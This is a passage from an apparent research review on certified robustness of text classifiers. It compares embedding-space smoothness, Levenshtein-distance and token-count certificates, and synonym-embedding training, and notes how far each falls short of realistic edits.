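Much of the theory about images relies on smoothness, meaning that a classifier's scores change slowly as the input changes. A small alteration then cannot overturn a clear lead for one class. Researchers often apply this to text by allowing small changes to word embeddings. But *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, even the two closest of 30,522 token embeddings differ by 0.030 in at least one coordinate. The paper's guarantees cover changes of 0.001 to 0.002, which are far too small to turn any token into another. They apply to an attacker who can alter the embeddings directly, which a spammer cannot do.

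*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) trains on altered embeddings that may not match any possible text, in the hope that the protection carries over to real text. Wang and Lin's small gain from shifted embeddings is only modest evidence that it does. The paper also trains on paraphrases written by a language model.

Another approach counts edits instead of measuring small numerical changes. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the first into the second, so "film" and "films" are one apart. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents this distance as the basis for a theory of smoothness for text. If each edit can reduce the leading class's advantage by at most 1, a text with an advantage of 2.5 keeps its predicted class after any two edits.

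Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, trained classifiers to obey such a limit. On AG News they could guarantee correct labels for 38.80% of texts after any single-character edit and for 13.93% after any two. These are lower bounds on robust accuracy, which may be much higher. Still, the theory is far from covering a realistic attack, since two edits are enough to misspell only two words. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) gives a related bound for language models that counts changed tokens instead of characters. It also reports that randomly varying how words are split into tokens during training makes a model less vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the split.

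Edit distance doesn't measure how much an edit changes the meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a review takes three single-character edits and can reverse the verdict, while replacing "film" with "documentary" takes many more and leaves the verdict unchanged. A classifier can instead be made smooth with respect to meaning by training it to give synonyms similar embeddings. According to *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), this protects it against synonym substitution but fails against misspellings and rewritten sentences.
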